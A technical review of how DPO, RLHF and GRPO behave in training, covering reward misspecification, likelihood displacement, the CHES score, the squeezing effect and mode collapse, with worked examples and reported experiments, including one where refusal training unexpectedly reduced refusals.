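The proof does not support that dividing line. When the condition fails, the proof assumes that every label on a pair favours the same response, and shows that pushing further toward the winner lowers the DPO loss. This is the unanimity problem again, and it arises whether or not the condition holds. When the condition holds, the proof instead assumes that labels occur at Bradley-Terry rates. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy at those rates, however the reference model ranks the pair. The two methods therefore differ here because of the distribution of the labels. The condition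 does identify the pairs that RLHF's own best policy ranks wrongly.

The 45.5% figure also needs careful interpretation. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the log-odds under the reference model had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the figure is close to the share of pairs that the starting model already ranked wrongly by total probability. Total probability depends heavily on length, since every extra token lowers it.

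Yang and colleagues also deliberately worsened the starting model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15% and 17%, against 24% to 28% for their own method, which requires a larger gap on pairs that are unlikely under the reference model. This is good evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad starting model, but it doesn't test the equivalence because they did not run RLHF from the same starting models.

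### Models that cannot express the reward

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF also assumes that the policy can take any form at all. A real network cannot, because its responses share parameters. Gopalan and colleagues show what DPO does in that case. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rewards that the network can imply, $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}(r)$ the win rate under reward $r$. With unlimited data, the reward implied by DPO's best policy is

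$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}(r^*) \,\|\, p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

DPO finds the true reward if $\mathcal{R}$ contains it. Otherwise, it finds the closest match in $\mathcal{R}$, and the numbers of comparisons determine how closeness is measured.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three equally likely. Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first response's reward is higher by 1, so DPO sets $\theta = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, this raises the probability of the first response from 33% to 67%, but it also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three, from 33% to 9%. The average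 reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, even though every label came from the true reward and the optimization was exact. If nearly all comparisons are instead between the first response and the second, $\theta$ becomes negative and the probability of the best response rises to 51%. RLHF with an accurate reward model would improve the average in either case.

How often this happens in large models is unclear. A developer knows the number of comparisons before training and can compute how the network's responses are tied together, but does not know the true reward. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the result, Gopalan said that in general there is no way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

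Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable offset so that the loss can account for preferences the network cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, for instance from 55.9% to 52.4% in biology and 27.3% to 23.6% in law. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when training could adjust only the last layer or a small add-on to it, as one would expect if the problem is what the network can express. A more direct test would be to vary the number of comparisons between particular kinds of answers and check whether the ranking flips.

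### Early stopping

Nobody trains DPO until a probability reaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the overfitting. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that, past a certain point, driving the implied reward toward infinity lowers the DPO loss only marginally. For a single pair, the loss is 0.69 when the gap in implied reward is 0, 0.31 when it is 1 and 0.007 when it is 5, and the gradient shrinks too.

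However, the policy moves much faster than one would expect from these numbers. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 already multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, when the loss has only just halved. A developer who relies on early stopping therefore controls the distance from the reference model mainly through the number of training steps, and $\beta$ no longer has its intended meaning. The alternative is to raise $\beta$, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) finds that DPO needs large values to avoid overfitting, and that these bias the result.

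However, a factor of 22,000 is less alarming for long responses, because spread over 300 tokens it changes the relative probability by about 3% per token. Any particular long answer was already very unlikely, and users would not miss it. The harm depends on whether lowering the probability of one answer also lowers the probability of similar ones, and we cannot determine that from a derivation that treats each response separately.

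The programming experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that it sometimes carries over quickly, since the success rate fell to zero after a single pass through the data. One pass is unlikely to have brought the policy close to the optimum, so the path that training took probably explains such an early collapse.

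## Likelihood displacement: preferred answers that become less likely

Developers use DPO to make a model more likely to give preferred answers. In many runs the probability of those answers falls instead, even though the loss also falls and the probability of the rejected answers drops further. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The definition also applies to a single preference pair.

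When a preferred response loses probability, other responses must gain it. This displacement is benign if those responses are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

### What the loss allows

The DPO loss depends on a pair of responses only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2. The table compares two policies that training could produce.

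| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response gains | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.40 | 0.616 |
| Displacement | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.616 |

In the last row, the preferred response has lost half its probability, so its log-probability has changed by −0.69. The rejected response has lost nine tenths, a change of −2.30. The gap between the two log-probabilities has widened by 1.61, so $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$ is 0.161 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.161) \approx 0.616$. The middle row has the same ratio of ten to one and therefore the same loss.

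This algebra shows that displacement is possible, but not whether to expect the last row rather than the middle one, or which other responses would gain the extra 0.38. Both depend on the model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

### Observation first, explanation later

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023, they wrote that, intuitively, its gradient raises the likelihood of preferred completions and lowers that of dispreferred ones. The gradient has a term for each of these effects, but each term also changes the likelihood of the other response. By the end of 2023, *Preference as Reward* had pointed out that the loss constrains only the ratio of the two likelihoods.

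In February 2024 Pal and colleagues reported that both probabilities can fall, and proposed a fix called DPO-Positive (DPOP). It subtracts a penalty inside the loss whenever the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

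In the displaced row of the table, the maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss there is 0.790, higher than the 0.693 at the start, so displacement of this size no longer reduces the loss. The loss in the middle row remains 0.616.

Several explanations appeared over the next few months, as Razin and colleagues recount. Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits. In April 2024 Tajwar and colleagues pointed to similar responses, limited model capacity and the interaction of many training examples, while Rafailov and others suggested that the cause was the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. In July Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and in October Razin and colleagues published the most detailed analysis so far. The possibility of displacement was in print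 before the first reports of it, but all these explanations came after those reports.

One of them is so short that somebody could easily have found it in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the argument, which starts from an identity that holds for any policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

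No training method can raise the average log-probability of the reference model's own samples above its starting value. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO, and the better the model imitates those responses, the more closely they resemble its own samples. Ren and Sutherland confirmed that the probability of preferred responses falls further during DPO when supervised fine-tuning has gone on for longer.

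However, this argument does not show that displacement is inevitable, because the preferred responses in a real dataset are not a representative sample from the reference model. If both responses in every pair come from that model, the inequality applies to preferred and rejected responses combined, so the likelihood of the preferred ones can rise as long as that of the rejected ones falls by at least as much. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models trained without supervised fine-tuning, so that step is not necessary for it to occur.

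### When two gradients overlap

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes at a rate proportional to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen only when the rejected response has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar enough directions.

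To find out when that happens, Razin and colleagues looked at the last step in a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and the dot product $W_z \cdot h$ is that token's score. The model converts the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum of the exponentials.

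The analysis treats each hidden embedding as freely adjustable, although in a real network they all come from shared weights. It also assumes very small steps and describes only the change at a given moment. For a single pair in which each response is one token, the result is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_w) = c\left[m - \big(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)\big)\, W_w \cdot W_l - \sum_{z \ne y_w, y_l} \pi(z)\, W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)\right]$$

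where $c$ is positive and $m$ is never negative. Two things can make the bracket negative. The preferred and rejected tokens may have similar unembeddings, or some other likely token may have an unembedding that points along $W_w - W_l$. The tokens that point most strongly in that direction also gain the most.

Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and that unembeddings have only two coordinates. The first is negative for words of denial and positive for words of agreement, and the second is higher for plainer words. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−1, −1) and "Yes" (1, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2). The denial cancels, because both words share it, and only plainness remains. If training moves the hidden embedding by (0, 2), the score of "No" rises by 2, that of "Yes" rises by 4 and that of "Never" falls by 2. Starting from probabilities of 0.80, 0.15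 and 0.05, "No" drops to 0.42, "Yes" climbs to 0.58 and "Never" nearly disappears. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown from 16 to over 800, so the loss has fallen. (The example holds the unembeddings fixed. Training them as well would push "No" back up to some extent.)

Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model would make a certain statement, fine-tuned each model to answer with one word, and ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of words and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

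| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No (with a space before it), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, Yes (with a space before it) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

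How far a preferred answer's probability falls is a poor guide to the harm done. The largest fall in the table was harmless because the probability moved from "Yes" to other spellings of "Yes". A smaller fall in the same model moved probability from "Sure" to "No".

The outcome also depended on how long training ran. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40 after five steps, and this was among the three largest increases in all eight stable runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer in the top three, and the probability of a lower-case "no" had risen by about 0.90. A theory that describes only the change at a given moment cannot predict that reversal, and a developer who stopped at step 5 would have had a much worse model than one who continued. Without the initial fine-tuning, Gemma-2B was the only model in which noticeable probability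 shifted to words with a different meaning. Replacing DPO with IPO did not prevent the problem in OLMo-1B, where the probability of "No" again fell to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

### The CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the rate of change also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

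$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the overlap condition, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients and reverses the sign, so a higher score means more displacement. The exact formula multiplies each product of two embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. CHES sets every coefficient to 1. This simplification is crude, since a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

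The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The researchers scored every pair in two preference datasets, took subsets of 512 pairs around five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly for all three models in the table above. A random ordering of five subsets has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct. On the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred responses became more likely. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the last hidden embeddings gave a useful ranking.

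This is much closer to a forecast than the general explanation of displacement. CHES can be computed before training in one pass through the data, and the theory predicts which pairs should show little or no displacement. But CHES only ranks the pairs. It does not predict how far the probability of a preferred answer will fall or which responses will become more likely.

Length may account for part of CHES's success. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive dot products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response tends to have a larger $H_l$ and a higher CHES. For example, the score is positive if $H_l$ is 1.5 times $H_w$ and negative if it is half of $H_w$. Razin and colleagues did not use the difference in length as a baseline, so it is unclear how much better CHES would do than counting tokens.

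### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In the most worrying result, training meant to make two chat models safer made them refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took about 435 unsafe requests, had each model write two answers per request, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. They then ran one pass of DPO on 85% of the requests. On those training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the remaining requests fell by similar amounts.

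The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another is the "No" over "Never" problem with whole sentences. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

Filtering by CHES prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which paired a refusal with a compliant answer. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Filtering still worked when they kept 15% of the pairs, but not when they kept more. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards the probability of the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates by less.

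A stricter comparison would have included a random 5% of the pairs. The filtered set contained only about 18 requests, less than one batch, so training had far less opportunity to change the model. But the set's small size cannot alone explain why refusals increased. The learning rate was also the highest at which training remained stable, and a lower one might have done less damage.

The same explanation fits a result from April 2024, six months before CHES existed. Xu and colleagues obtained a large gain in safe answers by removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label. This method requires only the labels, so a developer training a model to refuse could use it without computing embeddings.

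Displacement is often harmless when many answers are acceptable. This is the case for following general instructions, where Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models. In mathematics only a few answers are correct, so the probability that a preferred answer loses will usually go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

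### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from the part of training that lowers the probability of the rejected response. When a gradient step on the scores lowers one token's probability, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.60, the preferred answer 0.20, a third token 0.15 and the rejected token 0.05. A step of size 1 against the rejected token changes their scores by 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.95, respectively. The most likely token rises to 0.71 and the preferred answer falls to 0.16, even though the step did not directly push the preferred answer down. The effect is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common when the responses come from people or another model.

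But DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. In this simple case, the parts of the two pushes proportional to current probability cancel, leaving a score change of +1 for the preferred token, −1 for the rejected one and zero for the rest. The preferred answer rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if the hidden embedding is fixed and each response is a single token, DPO on one pair can never make the preferred response less likely. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland proved that squeezing occurs. In longer responses, the two pushes act after different preceding words, so the parts proportional to probability no longer cancel exactly.

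Ren and Sutherland's experiments are still good evidence of where the probability goes. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers. All of these became less likely during DPO. But the average log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was putting more probability on the tokens it already ranked highest, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

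Their analysis also led to the odd recommendation to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses less unlikely, so pushing them down should squeeze the other responses less. The probabilities of the other responses did fall more slowly. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge favoured the new method's answers over the standard method's only 47% of the time, but after four passes of DPO it favoured them 69% of the time. With Claude 3 as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. Because the theory led to a counterintuitive remedy that worked, this result supports it better than another explanation of a known curve would.

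But unlikely responses explain only part of displacement. It also occurred in the refusal experiment, where the models had generated the answers themselves, so the answers were not especially unlikely.

Later work has proposed more diagnoses but has not settled on one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that process images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO, and lists eleven papers that report falling probabilities. Many remedies weaken the push against rejected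 responses, so the success of any one of them is little evidence of which diagnosis is right.

Some reports also use the term "likelihood displacement" loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), another study of models for images and text, the implied reward of the preferred response rose early in DPO training and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected response fell to −25. A positive implied reward means that the response is still more likely than under the reference model, so the change over the whole run does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition. The same study found that three DPO-based methods, including standard DPO, all ended with a gap of about 27 between the two rewards, so a developer watching only the gap would have missed the large differences in the rewards of their preferred responses.

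### Which behaviours DPO learns first

In March 2024, a month after the first reports of displacement, Im and Li (2024) studied a different aspect of DPO training, its speed, in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a given personality or belief and "No" to statements that do not. For some traits, such as agreeableness, the model's embeddings of the two kinds of statement are far apart. For others, such as belief in total utilitarianism, they are close together. Im and Li call this distance distinguishability and show that it limits how quickly the last layer can change.

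When the data cover several behaviours, the first training step follows $\bar b$, the average of their directions $b_i$. Each $b_i$ is the mean embedding of the "Yes" statements for behaviour $i$ minus the mean embedding of the "No" statements. The first step improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. For example, if $b_1 = (4, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the average is $(2, 0.5)$ and the products are 8 and 0.5. The "Yes" and "No" means are four times as far apart for the first behaviour as for the second, but the first behaviour improves sixteen times as fast. If $b_2$ were $(-1, 0)$ instead, its product would be −1.5, and the second behaviour would get worse at first.

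Im and Li presented this theory as a formal account of loss curves they had already plotted, but they also tested some of its further consequences. They found that the more distinguishable behaviours were also learned faster when they trained all the layers, in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They also reasoned that DPO, by moving the two groups of statements further apart, should make a model easier to retrain on the opposite labels. When they tried this, the loss fell faster for models that had already been through DPO. This suggests that preference training can make its own reversal easier, which is worrying for anyone who releases a model's weights.

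None of this would have revealed displacement, because the theory describes only how quickly the gap between the two answers widens. The gap can widen just as quickly while both answers become less likely.

### Displacement in GRPO

GRPO also pushes down the probability of incorrect responses, so the same overlap can hold back correct ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that this happens frequently and calls it lazy likelihood displacement. The definition covers any correct response whose log-probability falls, or rises by less than a small constant, so it includes cases of slow learning that Razin and colleagues would not count.

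*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) directly tests the effect of pushing down incorrect responses by comparing standard GRPO with a version that ignores all of them. On most questions, ignoring them raised the probability of correct responses by significantly more. This does not mean that developers should discard incorrect responses, which may help exploration. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that the push against rejected answers contributes to DPO's better generalization compared with supervised fine-tuning.

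*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use search tools over several steps. Its theorem shows that correct responses gain little probability, or lose some, when the incorrect responses either were unlikely to begin with or have embeddings similar to those of the correct ones. The first condition resembles Ren and Sutherland's condition for squeezing, and the second resembles CHES. Finding similar conditions under a different objective lends some support to the gradient analysis, but it does not test the CHES score itself, which Razin and colleagues tested only on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

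Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, GRPO samples new responses throughout training, so if probability moves to wrong answers, those answers soon appear in the samples and training makes them less likely. This safeguard fails when every sampled response in a group is wrong, because the reward then provides no correction. The probability of one correct solution may also fall simply because the model has found another.

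## Mode collapse: the loss of variety after training

Mode collapse occurs when a trained model puts most of its probability on a few responses even though many others are equally good. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. For example, a collapsed model repeatedly asked for a random number will give the same one most of the time.

Concentration on fewer answers counts as mode collapse only when it removes answers as good as those that remain. Justified confidence is therefore not collapse. A model should nearly always name Paris as the capital of France, and a model that considers a claim 80% likely may do better to answer "probably" every time than "yes" in 80% of conversations. Collapse also differs from a lower temperature. Developers can make any model less random by lowering its temperature $T$, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales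 the results to sum to one. This never changes which tokens are more probable than others, and developers can reverse it by raising the temperature again.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes variety in the prediction of each token from variety in complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

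### An early case and its correction

The best-known early description is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, who borrowed the term from work on image generators. The post compares two OpenAI models, davinci, trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, also trained to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time, that there is no one answer, and often assigned over 99% probability to a token. Asked for a random integer up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number.

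A lower temperature could not have produced this, because the two models ranked the numbers in unrelated orders. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the stock answer became less common. But some variety remained. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were spread fairly evenly. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the collapse of a model's default answer from the loss of its ability to take other perspectives when prompted.

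The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Soon afterwards janus learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Commenters there cite OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Those samples came from earlier trained models, so text-davinci-002 may have copied a collapse that RLHF had caused in one of them, but outsiders could not check this. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* presents early experiments in which some RLHF models produced more varied outputs than their base models.

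Better evidence against RLHF came in October 2023, when *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues) compared the stages of training and found that RLHF models gave less varied outputs than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, adds that RLHF can damage calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. This suggests that some of the added confidence is unjustified.

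The loss of variety was already well known when GX-Chen and colleagues derived it from the RLHF objective in October 2025, so their result explains it after the fact. However, the formula behind the result had been available for years, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had given variety as a reason for the KL penalty.

### What the tilted optimum implies for variety

At the tilted optimum, the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives both responses equal probability and the first response's reward is 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response would win only 52.5% of comparisons. At the optimum, it is $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the second.

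| β | Odds of the better response over the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a perfectly trained policy would in practice never give the second response, even though raters could hardly tell the two apart. At DeepSeekMath's 0.04, with the same gap, it would give the second response about one time in thirteen.

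When rewards differ and the reference model prefers the worse response, there is one value of $\beta$ at which the two become equally likely. In a toy simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. Setting the odds to one gives

$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.75}{-4.05 + 5.95} \approx 0.132$$

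The policy should favour the more familiar response above this value of $\beta$ and the better one below it. The trained policies did switch between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. The forecast gave a number using only quantities known before training, which most derivations in this field do not do. But the experiment tested only whether a very simple policy reaches its optimum, since the rest of the forecast follows by algebra.

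When two answers earn equal rewards, as is normal with an answer checker, the optimum keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model at every $\beta$. This explains why a trained model may lack variety, but not why it would lose variety it had before.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model. But because both numbers earn the same reward, the ratio of 1s to 2s would have stayed the same at the tilted optimum, and no run could have settled on 2. The optimum therefore doesn't explain the collapse on its own.

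### Mode anchoring

The same formula suggests a repair. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks an anchor $z$, the response that the reference model finds likeliest among those with a reward of at least some threshold $\tau$. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and replaces each one above it with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

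Inserting this into the tilted optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every response above the threshold receives the same probability. In the three-response example at $\beta = 0.5$, the anchor is program B, and the reward of the less familiar correct program C rises from 1 to 1.55. The optimal probability of the wrong program A falls from 0.17 to 0.12, B's falls from 0.62 to 0.44, and C's rises from 0.21 to 0.44.

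On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned the correct format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model. They then measured quality with a second reward model and counted functionally distinct answers. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sample with the average of the others.

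| Model | Quality on test prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for quality and 0.25 for distinct answers, so only the last row is clearly better than RLOO on both. Standard training had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to repair. MARA also has a drawback that these tests would not reveal. It gives the largest bonuses to the responses that are least likely under the reference model, so an unlikely response that a flawed reward model overrates gains as much probability as a good one.

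### A proof that collapse is impossible

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the same optimum to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They argue that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the tilted optimum does too, because it multiplies that probability by an exponential, which is always positive. They conclude that the penalized model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

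The first half of the argument is correct, and it does not conflict with the result of GX-Chen and colleagues. In the last row of the earlier table, the less favoured response has a probability of about $10^{-43}$, which is greater than zero. But at a billion samples per second, it would appear about once in $10^{34}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so no user would ever see it. A language model computes probabilities with exponentials, so it gives every token some probability however it was trained. The theorem therefore applies equally to a model that in practice always answers 97.

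The responses users see depend on the odds, which depend on the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the best responses as the penalty shrinks, and GX-Chen and colleagues quantified this effect.

### Raters who prefer typical text

The cause may also lie in the data. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the collapse to typicality bias, a taste among raters for familiar text. The reward model then learns a score that mixes true quality with familiarity. If familiarity adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the true reward, the optimum becomes

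$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Two equally good answers no longer keep their original odds. If one starts three times as likely, the odds rise to 9 to 1 when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and to 729 to 1 when $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$. A reward that is only slightly wrong therefore reduces variety at the optimum. The same loss could occur in supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, as with text-davinci-002, since raters who like familiar text would select it.

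The formula predicts that equally good answers should keep their order of likelihood after training. The random numbers do not fit this prediction, because all the integers are equally good, yet the favourite changed from 42 to 97. Typicality therefore cannot fully explain that result, at least if davinci is a fair stand-in for the model OpenAI started from. It also cannot explain collapse under an answer checker, which does not favour familiar text.

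### How equally good answers drift apart

To explain collapse with equal rewards, we need the path of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, trained by gradient ascent on the average reward with no penalty. Write $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ for its advantage, here its reward minus the current average. Then

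$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

The policy learns more from outcomes that it produces more often, so the advantage is multiplied by the probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

In the three-response example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only A is wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so B and C both have an advantage of 0.6. The log-odds of B over C grow at a rate of $0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. Solving the equations for the whole run gives the following:

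| Correct answers | B | C | Odds of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 |

Programs B and C are equally good, but B gains nearly all the probability that A loses. By contrast, a tilted optimum with 99% correct answers would still have odds of 3 between B and C. This difference appears well before training nears its limit.

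Sinha and colleagues overstate the result in two ways. They describe the odds as growing exponentially, but in this example the odds grow roughly with the square root of training time, because the advantages shrink as errors disappear. They also say that collapse doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm, but the natural gradient is a counterexample. This update rule measures steps by the change in the policy instead of the change in the parameters. Under it, the log-odds between answers $i$ and $j$ change at a rate of $r_i - r_j$, so equally rewarded answers would keep their original odds.

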